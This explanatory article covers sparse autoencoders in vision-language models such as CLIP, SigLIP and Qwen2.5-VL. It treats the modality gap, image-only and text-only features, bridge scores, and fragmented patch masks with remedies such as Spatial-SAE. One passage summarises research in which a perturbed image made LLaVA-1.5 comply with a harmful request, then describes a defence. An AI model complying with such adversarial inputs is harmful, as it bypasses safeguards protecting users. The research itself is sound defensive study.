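# Sparse autoencoder features in vision-language models: consistency across images and text, and the fragmentation of visual features

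## Vision-language models and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger model as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction in the dictionary and, for every input, an activation value that sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. Researchers train SAEs in the hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as "dog" or "baseball", so that a person can look at the active features and see what the model has represented.

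Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular through work on language models. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied them to vision-language models, which process both images and text. In these models, SAEs often fail to learn one feature per concept. Some features cover scattered or unrelated parts of an image. Others respond to a concept in images but not in text, or the reverse. Which of these problems a researcher can observe depends on the kind of model and the activations the SAE takes as input.

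### Dual encoders and generative models

A dual encoder consists of one network for images and another for text, with outputs in a shared vector space. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The encoders turn a batch of N pairs into N image vectors and N text vectors. Contrastive training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings. CLIP was trained with batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step involved about a billion pairings. SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2 keep the two encoders but change the loss.

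CLIP reduces an image to one vector and a caption to another. For text, it takes the activation at the marker that ends the sentence and projects it linearly into the space shared by images and text. For images, the vector comes from a special "class" token, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains. Each vector has 512 numbers in one common version of CLIP and 768 in a larger one, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025). Most SAE studies of dual encoders use these final vectors, which have no separate entry for each part of the image.

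Generative vision-language models, which write text in response to images, handle an image differently. The main example here is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Its vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network then joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and maps them to the width of the language model's word vectors, which is 3,584 numbers in the 7B version. The merged vectors then enter the language model's context, where a "patch" therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step as no different from adding the embedding of any other token. An image of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 of the original patches and 256 image tokens, which pass through the same 28 layers as the words of the user's question.

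The two designs share parts. Gemma 3, a generative model from Google, uses a SigLIP image encoder and pools 4,096 patch vectors into 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The Qwen3-VL encoder starts from SigLIP-2 weights (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5-VL encoder from scratch, but the first stage of training was also CLIP-style. Findings about dual encoders are therefore relevant to the input side of many generative models, although later layers can rearrange the encoder's output.

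### The modality gap

Contrastive training makes a caption's vector more similar to its own image's vector than to those of other images, but it does not make the two coincide. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text vectors for 5,000 image-caption pairs lay in two completely separate regions of the shared space. They called this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector, which was 0.82 in CLIP. All of CLIP's vectors have length 1, so the largest possible distance between two of them is 2.

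They argue that the gap begins before training. The output vectors of a deep network crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading in all directions. The average cosine similarity between two vectors was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder, where an even spread would give a value near zero. Two networks with different random starting weights produce different cones, even on identical data. In their account, contrastive training then preserves the separation. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations from other researchers, including too little training, mismatched pairs, and captions that carry less information than their images. It also notes that attempts to close the gap after training have sometimes made the model worse at its tasks, so the gap is not simply a defect.

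The gap also appears in models other than CLIP. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) found separate image and text cones in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 (a model trained by prediction rather than contrastive learning). Image and text vectors were almost perpendicular on average. An SAE therefore receives very different vectors for a photograph of a giraffe and the text "a giraffe", even though the model can match them.

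### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector of D numbers. The SAE has N features, with N much larger than D, and works in two steps:

- Encoder: z = σ(E(x − b) + c)
- Decoder: x̂ = Wz + b

The encoder matrix E computes one score per feature, the vectors b and c are learned offsets, and the function σ turns most scores into zeros. The result is z, a list of N activation values. The decoder multiplies each value by the feature's direction, which is a column of W, and sums the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.

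Early SAEs for language models used a σ that sets negative scores to zero, together with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the activation values times a constant λ, so having many active features raises the loss. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this penalty also pushes useful activations towards zero. They replaced it with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. On OpenAI's language models, TopK gave a better reconstruction at the same sparsity.

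In a toy example with D = 3, N = 4, k = 2 and offsets of zero, the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with the input x = (2, 1, 0.1).

| Feature | Direction | Score | Value kept by TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| ball | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| grass | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| tennis | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.68 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 0), and the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. With k = 1, only the "dog" feature would stay active and the error would rise to 1.01. We named the features here to make the example easier to follow, but a real SAE gets no names or labels. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each feature afterwards to work out what it seems to mean.

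TopK uses the same number of features for a blank wall as for a crowded street. BatchTopK instead applies the limit across a whole batch. With 100 inputs and k = 20, it keeps the 2,000 largest activations in the batch, so some inputs get more than 20 and others fewer. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five decomposition methods on 600,000 vectors from their four models. The SAE variants did best, with BatchTopK slightly better than TopK and JumpReLU, which keeps activations that exceed a threshold instead of a fixed number of them.

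The numbers are much larger for generative models. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each input has 3,584 dimensions, the dictionary holds 114,688 features (32 per dimension), and TopK keeps 256 of them, or about 0.2%. Image patches and text tokens share one encoder and dictionary, and the basic training objective treats them the same way.

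### Dead features

Many features in a large SAE stop activating during training. Under TopK, a feature that is never among the k largest activations gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stays inactive. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of features were dead.

Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead features to reconstruct the error x − x̂ left by the live features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains that this works by giving dead features a gradient signal again. Together with better starting weights, the loss cut the share of dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features. However, in tests on synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that dead features became more common in BatchTopK SAEs when the number of active features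 was very low (around 15), even with the auxiliary loss. Most of these dead features still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive.

A dead feature has no images or words to interpret, so a result such as "30% of features are consistent" means little unless the reader knows whether the total includes dead and near-dead features.

### Why one feature per concept

The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect any match between directions and concepts. In the version that Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If that is right, the activation for a photograph of a dog with a ball is roughly the sum of a "dog" vector, a "ball" vector and terms for whatever else is there, and an SAE can try to recover those terms. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because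 the directions need only be almost perpendicular. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes this as the superposition hypothesis and notes that it causes some interference between concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that under the linear hypothesis the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

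It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples: language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they use in addition along a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute. The survey also describes a model trained on the board game Othello, where a linear classifier could tell black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers labelled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead. The model did represent the stones linearly, but in terms that people had not thought of first. The same could easily happen with visual concepts, whose boundaries people judge by eye.

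If each concept has one feature, that feature's activation can be used as evidence of what the model represents. When a "dog" feature is active exactly when the model represents a dog, an inactive feature also shows that the model isn't representing one. But if the feature also responds to lawns, it can be active when no dog is represented, and if it doesn't respond to the written word "dog", it can be inactive when one is.

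The other use is steering, in which a researcher raises or lowers a feature's activation, puts the changed vector back into the model, and observes the output. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge. Steering also works with images. *SAVERA* (2026) cites experiments by Pach and colleagues in which changes to SAE features in a vision encoder altered what a multimodal language model wrote. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) want to edit a concept in a text vector so that it changes an image or a sound, which requires the concept to have the same feature in both modalities.

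### Two ways to miss

The training loss does not measure whether features correspond to concepts. In an extreme example from Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing a direction wherever there is data, but it would explain nothing. In vision-language models, features that reconstruct activations well can fail to be meaningful in two ways. One is fragmentation, where a feature's activation mask (the set of image patches where it is active) misses parts of the concept's region or covers unrelated ones. For example, Liao and colleagues found that a feature for a park bench was also active on grass. The other is a modality split, where the same concept activates different features in images than in text.

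Only an SAE that takes patch activations as input can reveal fragmentation. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, an SAE on CLIP's final vector returns one "dog" activation value for the whole image, so there is no map to check for holes. An SAE on a middle layer of Qwen2.5-VL returns a value for every patch, and the patches with positive values form a mask that can be compared with the dog. The difference depends on the activations rather than the model, because a patch-based CLIP image encoder also has patch activations in its inner layers, and an SAE trained on them would produce masks.

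A modality split can arise in either setting if the SAE takes both images and text. It is easier to check in a dual encoder, where each image vector is paired with a caption vector and one can compare their active features directly. A generative model processes a few hundred image patches and perhaps a dozen words, with no rule for matching patches to words. Liao and colleagues therefore collect the patches and the words that most strongly activate a feature, have language models summarise each set, and check whether the two summaries agree. Their measure of consistency thus depends on the quality of those summaries.

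## Features that fire only for images or only for text

Kaushik and colleagues define a modality-split dictionary by the most extreme case, in which images and texts never have an active feature in common. Take a dictionary W that can write every vector in the shared space as a sum of at most K feature directions, x = Wz. The support of z, or supp(z), is the set of features with nonzero values. The dictionary is modality-split if

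supp(z₁) ∩ supp(z₂) = ∅

for every image vector x₁ = Wz₁ and every text vector x₂ = Wz₂, whichever K-sparse codes one chooses for them. The condition applies to all images and texts, not only to matching pairs. One feature that fires for one photograph and one sentence is enough to break it.

In a modality-split dictionary, the code of every image is perpendicular to the code of every text. This makes zero-shot classification with the codes impossible, because that method labels an image with the class name whose vector is most similar, and every class name would tie at zero. Kaushik and colleagues tried zero-shot classification with a standard TopK SAE that they had trained on CLIP vectors of captioned images. It had 8,192 features, 32 of them active per input. Its codes gave the right label for 65.7% of images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would get 10%. The original CLIP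 vectors reached 91.6%. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, accuracy was 30.3% for the codes and 68.6% for the original vectors.

A standard SAE does not strictly split its features by modality, but its codes lose much of CLIP's alignment between images and text. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the loss, since an SAE trained to share features across images and text reached 84.2% on CIFAR-10 with the same number of active features.

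*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) uses the looser definition of a modality split, which applies to one concept at a time. If "dog" has one feature for photographs and another for captions, that concept is split under this definition, but the dictionary still isn't modality-split under the strict definition if any feature is active for every input.

### The modality score

Papadimitriou and colleagues measure the split one feature at a time. The modality score of a feature is

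mean activation on images / (mean activation on images + mean activation on texts)

where inputs that don't activate the feature count as zeros. A feature that fires only for images has a score of 1, and one that fires only for text has a score of 0. If the mean activation is 0.03 on images and 0.01 on captions, the score is 0.75.

The score compares averages, so it mixes how often a feature fires with how strongly it fires. A feature that fires at 0.2 on 10% of images and at 1.0 on 2% of captions gets 0.5, the same as a feature that behaves identically in both. The score also doesn't measure meaning, so a feature that fires for dogs in photographs and for the word "however" in captions could get 0.5 too.

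Papadimitriou and colleagues passed COCO, a dataset of photographs with captions, through their four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). They scaled the output vectors to length 1 and trained BatchTopK SAEs on them for 30 epochs, with 4,096 features and five active features per input. In all four models, the modality scores peaked at 0 and 1, with some features around 0.5. The peaks became much more pronounced when they weighted each feature by its average activation, which they call its energy. They report that almost all of the activation went to features nearly exclusive to one modality, but they give no exact percentage.

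Costa, Fel and colleagues (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025) found the same pattern in these four models using equal numbers of images and captions. But the scores were much more evenly spread when they used a different SAE, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. The modality score therefore depends on both the model and the SAE, and does not directly measure how CLIP represents concepts.

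### Whether the same features come back

One-modality features are less interesting if they change with every training run. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 vectors from different random starting weights. For each pair of SAEs, they matched every feature in one dictionary to a feature in the other to maximize total cosine similarity, then averaged the similarity across matches. This average, which they call stability, was only 0.16 across all 4,096 features.

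The low figure comes mostly from features that rarely fire. The 512 features with the highest energy accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and when the researchers compared only the top 512 from each run, stability rose to 0.92. Features for common concepts such as "red" or "two women" reappeared reliably across runs, but those for rare concepts such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts didn't, even though people could often interpret them.

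They also varied the training data from five images per text to five texts per image. More text produced more text features, and more images produced more image features, but the high-energy features stayed in similar positions on a two-dimensional map of the dictionary. The split among the high-energy features is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run or data mixture. This doesn't show that the split is in the model, because a consistent bias in SAE training would produce an equally stable split.

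*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a different result from an exploratory experiment on LLaVA 1.5, a generative model. For most of the ImageNet classes examined, the top 1% of SAE features for images of the class overlapped with the top 1% for text about it. Features that are active for nearly any input would also produce some overlap, so the result would be stronger evidence of features shared for a specific class if images of one class and text about another overlapped less.

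### The bridge score

Two features can link an image to its caption even if one fires only for images and the other only for text. Suppose an SAE has one giraffe feature for images, with direction (0.8, 0, 0.6), and another for text, with direction (0, 0.8, 0.6). Only images use the first coordinate and only text uses the second, but both directions have a component of 0.6 along the third. Their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a photograph and a caption that activate these features will have similar vectors.

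The bridge score of Papadimitriou and colleagues looks for such pairs. To compute it for features i and j:

1. Take many images with their matching captions and compute the SAE code of each.
2. For each pair, multiply the activation of feature i on the image by the activation of feature j on the caption.
3. Average these products over all pairs. The result is high if the two features tend to be active together.
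4. Multiply the average by the cosine similarity of the two feature directions.

Repeating this for every i and j gives a matrix B with one row and one column per feature. In their notation,

B = E[z_image z_textᵀ] ⊙ DDᵀ

where E is the average over matching pairs, D is the dictionary with one direction per row, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry.

For example, an image feature for giraffes might have activations of 0.8 and 0.6 on two photographs of giraffes and 0 on a photograph of a street. The table pairs this feature with three text features, using invented numbers.

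| Text feature | Activation on the three captions | Average product | Cosine similarity | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| giraffe | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.233 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| grass | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.133 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| "this is text" | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.420 | 0 | 0 |

The text marker has the highest average product because it is active on every caption. Its bridge score is still zero because its direction is orthogonal to that of the image feature.

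If the feature directions dᵢ have length 1, the entries of the matrix B also add up to the average dot product between the SAE's reconstructions of matching images and captions. This is because the SAE rebuilds an image vector as the sum of zᵢdᵢ and a caption vector as the sum of wⱼdⱼ, so their dot product is the sum of zᵢwⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) over all i and j. The diagonal entries of B are the contributions of shared features, and the others are the contributions of pairs of different features. In a strictly modality-split dictionary, the diagonal is zero, but the total can still be high. The codes would then be useless for matching images with captions, even though the vectors rebuilt from them could still work.

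The links between image features and text features are many-to-many. In CLIP, Papadimitriou and colleagues found a text feature for bananas linked to image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand, or cut up. In SigLIP, a feature for photographs of many disorganised things was linked most strongly to text features for groups and rows of objects, such as a line of elephants. They also found that many feature directions separate images from text poorly, even though the features fire for only one of the two.

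A high bridge score doesn't prove that two features represent the same concept. Giraffes and savannas often appear together, so their features can score highly if their directions are also similar. The score also favours common concepts, because a pair of features active in one image out of 10,000 has a very low average product. Someone who wants to edit "banana" in both modalities still has to find and change several features.

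### Sorting CLIP's coordinates by modality

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, apply a similar measure to each of the 1,024 coordinates of the output vectors in the CLIP versions they used. For each of more than 10,000 image-caption pairs, they divide the coordinate's absolute value in the image vector by the sum of its absolute values in the image and caption vectors. The average of these ratios is the coordinate's modality dominance score.

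This average of ratios can differ a lot from a ratio of averages. Suppose a unit has values of 1.0 and 0 on two images and 0.1 on each of their captions. Its modality score is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, while its modality dominance score is (0.91 + 0) / 2, or 0.45. If a unit is inactive for both halves of a pair, the ratio is 0 / 0. A sparse SAE feature is inactive for both halves of most pairs, so its modality dominance score depends on how the researcher handles those pairs.

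Yan and colleagues call a coordinate image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average of all coordinates, and text-dominant if it is more than one below. They call the rest cross-modal. Because CLIP's scores lean towards images overall, a text-dominant coordinate may still lean towards images, but less than the others do. Their examples include an image-dominant coordinate for blue water, a text-dominant one for affectionate couples, and a cross-modal one for outdoor activities.

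To test the labels, they set one group of coordinates to zero and classified images or texts from what remained:

| Task | Nothing removed | Dominant group removed | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 77.6% | 75.0% (426 image-dominant) | 75.7% |
| Texts | 71.3% | 68.3% (554 text-dominant) | 69.3% |

Removing coordinates by label rather than at random made a difference of only 0.7 points for images and 1.0 point for texts. The group sizes also leave just 44 cross-modal coordinates, although Yan and colleagues describe this group as the majority. The stated rule cannot produce these sizes, because with 426 scores more than one standard deviation above the average and 554 more than one below, the standard deviation would have to be larger. The test may have used another cut-off.

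A second experiment had a larger effect. Yan and colleagues altered a harmless landscape image so that its CLIP vector resembled that of an image of a harmful written request. LLaVA-1.5 then complied with the request in 73% of attempts. They tried to undo the attack by moving some coordinates of the altered image's vector towards those of an image with a friendly message. The attack's success rate fell to 25% when they moved text-dominant coordinates, 35% with cross-modal ones, 54% with a random selection and 63% with image-dominant ones. All these vectors represent images, so the text-dominant coordinates clearly carry information about images too, at least when the image contains writing.

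Yan and colleagues also trained an SAE with 1,024 features on CLIP and measured how similar the 20 inputs that most activate each unit are to one another, relative to random inputs. For captions, this similarity was 0.146 higher in text-dominant SAE features than in image-dominant ones, but for images it was only 0.005 higher in image-dominant features than in text-dominant ones. Both differences were slightly negative for CLIP's own coordinates, so the labels fit SAE features better, mainly for text. The researchers did not check the labels with human judges, and they studied only CLIP-type models.

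### Which one-modality features count as failures

A feature that fires for only one modality may be working correctly. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish the inputs that activate a feature from the information it carries. A feature for badly cropped photographs carries information about images alone, so it needn't fire for ordinary captions. A feature is faulty if it fires for only one modality but carries information that both share.

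They tested for this by removing one-modality features and measuring the loss in retrieval, the task of matching images with texts. With standard SAEs that pick features one at a time, the loss was 0.224 for a small CLIP model, 0.039 for a larger one and 0.001 for a large version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. One-modality features evidently carried information that image-text matching needs in the small CLIP model, but almost none in the large OpenCLIP model. The importance of these features can therefore differ greatly between models, even when they look equally one-sided in a histogram.

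A feature can work correctly in both modalities and still score as almost image-only if captions rarely mention its concept. One of the CLIP features from Papadimitriou and colleagues fires for old outdoor photographs with rounded edges. Someone who captions such a photograph will probably describe the scene and ignore the edges. Suppose a feature responds perfectly to rounded edges in both modalities, with equal strength, but rounded edges appear in 1% of photographs and are mentioned in 0.01% of captions. Its modality score is then 0.01 / 0.0101, or 0.99.

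Captions that do mention rounded edges would test this. If the feature that fires for the images also fires for these captions, there is no failure. If a different feature fires, the concept is split. If CLIP's text vector contains no information about the edges, there is nothing for the SAE to extract, and an image-only feature is correct.

Some SigLIP features fire only for text. One fires for captions with words such as "maybe", "probably" and "should", which have no obvious equivalent in photographs. Another fires for captions about blue objects. Blue is visible in photographs, so this is a failure if photographs of blue objects activate a different feature.

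**Some features mark only that the input is text.** The concept is the modality itself, so a modality score of 0 is correct. Such a feature can help an SAE reconstruct its inputs, because image and text vectors lie in different regions (the modality gap). Dhimoïla and colleagues trained an SAE to align the two modalities and found that most of its features fired for both, while a few one-modality features with very high energy acted as modality markers. Removing the one-modality features nearly closed the gap and left retrieval intact.

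Markers can make the energy-weighted histograms understate how much content features are shared between images and text. If every caption activates a text marker at 0.6 and four content features at 0.2 each, the marker accounts for 0.6 / 1.4, or 43%, of the activation. That 43% would have a modality score of 0 even if all the content features were shared with images.

A feature can be active in both modalities but at very different rates. The difference can be harmless or a partial failure, and the modality score can be the same in both cases. Suppose dogs appear in 5% of photographs and 1% of captions, and a feature fires with equal strength for 90% of the dogs in each. Its average activations on images and text are in the ratio 4.5 to 0.9, which gives a modality score of 0.83. The feature works well, and the imbalance only reflects what people choose to write about.

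Now suppose dogs appear in 5% of photographs and 5% of captions, but the feature fires for 90% of the dog photographs and only 18% of the dog captions. The score is again 0.83. This time, most dog captions don't activate the feature, and if they activate another one instead, "dog" is largely split between the two. Under the strict definition of Kaushik and colleagues, the feature would still count as shared, because one photograph and one caption that activate it are enough. Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in both modalities. That criterion would flag both dog features, including the one that works for both photographs and captions. To distinguish the two cases, one has to compare how often the feature fires for photographs that contain the concept and for captions that contain it.

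## Features that cover scattered parts of an image

A feature in a patch-level SAE can be accurate in one part of an image and inaccurate in another. Liao and colleagues show examples from a standard SAE on layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They divided each image into 20 regions by grouping patches that attend to each other and lie close together. For each region they examined, they picked the feature whose activation mask fitted it best. Even these features often missed part of the region or covered something else.

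### Spill and incomplete coverage

Fragmentation combines spill, where a feature is active outside the region it should cover, and incomplete coverage, where it misses parts of that region. The park-bench feature spilled onto grass, the best feature for a hat was also active on the wearer's black suit, and a chair feature was also active around the chair. Coverage was incomplete in a picture with glasses on two tables, where the best feature missed the glass on the further table. A banana feature was active on only some of the banana's patches.

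A mask can have both faults, but they cause different problems for someone editing the model. Suppressing the bench feature wherever it is active would also change how the model represents the grass, while suppressing the glasses feature would leave the representation of one of the glasses unchanged.

Some of the spill may come from how the researchers chose the features. The names "bench" and "hat" describe the regions they started from, not what the features respond to across many images. If the dictionary has no hat feature, the best match for the hat may be a feature for black cloth, which should fire on the suit as well. The spill would then be due to a missing concept in the dictionary rather than a flaw in the feature. Looking at other images that activate the feature would help distinguish these two cases.

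### Intersection over union

The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU). If M is the set of patches where the feature is active and C is the set of patches in the region, then

IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

The IoU is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share no patch. Suppose a region has 12 patches, and a feature is active on 6 of them and on 4 patches elsewhere. The two sets share 6 patches and together cover 16, so the IoU is 6/16, or 0.375. The table compares this mask with two others for the same region.

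| Active inside | Active outside | IoU | Share of region covered | Share of mask inside region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.375 | 50% | 60% |
| 12 | 20 | 0.375 | 100% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

The first two masks have the same IoU, although one misses half the region and the other covers all of it plus a large area outside it. The last two columns show these two faults separately. Many studies combine the two values into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.55 for the first mask.

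Liao and colleagues compare each mask with every region in the image and keep the highest IoU, which can penalise a correct feature. Suppose an image contains two bananas, each covering 8 patches, and the grouping has put them in different regions. A banana feature that is active on exactly these 16 patches scores 8/16, or 0.5, against either region. A feature that finds only one of the bananas scores 8/8, or 1. If the grouping had put both bananas in one region, the first feature would score 1 and the second 0.5.

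A mask made of separate pieces is therefore not always an error. Whether it is an error depends on the regions, which come from the model's attention and the distance between patches, with no human labels. The researchers' judgments also vary. In the picture with the two tables, they count it as an improvement when a feature covers the glasses on both tables, but they prefer features that distinguish individual people to one that covers everybody.

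Patch size and the activation threshold also affect how far a feature's mask extends past an object. A patch at the edge of a bench may contain a lot of grass, and in a region of 3 by 4 patches, 10 of the 12 lie on the border. The mask includes every patch where the feature has a positive activation, however weak. With 256 features active on every patch, some of these activations may be too weak to matter. If a feature has a value of 5 on the bench and 0.1 on the grass, a threshold of 1 would remove the grass from the mask.

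### PatchSAE

Many patch-level features have masks that seem to cover the right part of the image. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on the image encoder of a CLIP model. PatchSAE has 49,152 features and takes the output of the eleventh of the encoder's 12 layers, where an image consists of 196 patches and a class token. One feature was active on the hen in two images with different styles or settings. Other features were active on yellow flowers, a dog's nose, or the printed word "MILK".

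The evidence that these masks fit their objects comes from selected examples. For the hens, Lim and colleagues chose three interpretable features from the ten most active in each image. They also tested whether the features matter for classification. CLIP labelled 68.3% of ImageNet images correctly with its original activations and 64.8% with the SAE's reconstruction. Removing the features most often active for a class lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number at random had little effect until the number became large. The features clearly carry information about the class, but a hen feature could do so even if half its mask covered the grass.

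### A loss that ignores the layout of patches

One explanation for fragmentation is that the training loss for an image is the sum of the losses for its patches, with no term that compares one patch's features with its neighbour's. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patch activations together with their codes doesn't change the loss. Some SAEs, such as the one in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), learn from individual patch vectors sampled at random rather than from whole images.

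With the TopK rule, for example, this can leave a hole in a mask. Suppose k = 2 and the "dog" feature scores 0.9 on two neighbouring patches of a dog. On the first patch, "fur" scores 1.2 and nothing else scores above 0.5, so TopK keeps "fur" and "dog". The second patch also contains a collar, which scores 1.0, so TopK keeps "fur" and "collar" and drops "dog", although the score for "dog" hasn't changed. The loss doesn't penalise the hole as long as the second patch is still well reconstructed.

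Mencattini and colleagues found that neighbouring patches contain information about each other in DINOv2, an image model trained without text. A patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than an equal number of random patches from the same image. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last. The standard loss in effect assumes that each patch selects its features independently, which describes these activations poorly.

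To test whether this assumption causes fragmentation, they built an SAE with a different one. Their Spatial-SAE splits the code of each patch i into a smooth part sᵢ and a local part rᵢ. It predicts the smooth part from the neighbouring patches without looking at patch i itself, and the local part then accounts for what remains, such as an edge or a small object. The loss includes a penalty on differences between neighbours,

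(μ/2) Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the pair, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Another term encourages the local parts of neighbouring patches to differ.

For example, in a row of six patches, a feature might be active at strength 1 on three. The patterns 1 1 1 0 0 0 and 1 0 1 0 1 0 have the same sparsity penalty. But the first has one pair of unequal neighbours and the second has five, so with equal weights the new penalty is five times as large for the scattered pattern.

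The first test used synthetic data on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, where the researchers knew which concepts were in each patch. They ran 300 comparisons for each of four SAE types and used F1 to measure how well the features fired in the right places. The spatial version had a higher F1 in every comparison for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85% of comparisons for ReLU, the older type that sets negative scores to zero. The spatial version's reconstruction was always worse except with JumpReLU, where it was always better.

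To test whether the gain came from the penalty or from splitting the code into two parts, the researchers trained the same model without the penalty (μ = 0). The penalty raised F1 in every setting, by up to 6.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that the penalty itself helps, at least on data in which most concepts extend over neighbouring patches.

They then trained SAEs on DINOv2 activations for photographs in which every object and surface has a label. For each labelled class, they took the best feature and divided its F1 by that of a linear classifier trained to detect the class. With TopK SAEs, the average ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. A second score compares pairs of patches the same distance apart and measures how much more alike their codes are when both patches are in the same labelled area. This score rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Results also improved for the other three SAE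 types.

A penalty on scattered masks makes masks less scattered almost by definition. The comparison with labels is more informative, because smoother masks could have fitted the objects worse. The penalty also reduced reconstruction quality, mostly in fine detail. The standard SAE explained more of the variance, by 0.11 at low spatial frequencies (broad patterns) and by 0.37 at high ones (sharp changes between patches).

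Of the proposed causes, the loss has the strongest experimental support, but the direct test used a model that doesn't process text. For Qwen2.5-VL, the closest evidence comes from S²AE, which Liao and colleagues train with penalties based on groups of patches. S²AE has a higher average IoU than the standard SAE. In both studies, the improved features still fall well short of a perfect fit, so the loss is unlikely to be the only cause.

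### Similar colours and textures

According to Liao and colleagues, the hat feature is also active on the suit, likely because both are black. They give another example of a rice feature that is active on a shelf of similar colour.

This explanation is based on looking at images. It could be tested by recolouring the suit and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. If the activation disappeared when the suit was red, colour would be the cause. Making the hat red and keeping the suit black would show whether the feature responds to hats at all. If the feature stayed active on the suit but not on the red hat, it would be a feature for black things, and its mask would be correct.

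Shared colour also can't explain incomplete coverage. The glass on the further table presumably resembled the nearer ones, yet the feature missed it.

### Activations that depend on other parts of the image

A feature's scattered coverage could also come from attention in the vision-language model rather than from the SAE. In a vision transformer, the usual kind of image encoder, each attention layer lets a patch take in information from other patches. After many layers, the vector at a background patch may contain information about an object on the other side of the image. A feature that is active at that patch can accurately reflect the vector, even though the patch itself shows only floor.

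Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained one SAE per layer of a large CLIP image encoder on 500 million patches. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. They traced the activation back through the SAE and the encoder to estimate how much each input patch contributed to it. The largest contributions came from spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

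They checked the estimates with insertion tests:

1. Start with a blank image and rank the patches of the original, either by estimated contribution or by the feature's activation on them.
2. Add the patches to the blank image in that order.
3. After each addition, run the model again and record how much of the feature's original activation has returned.

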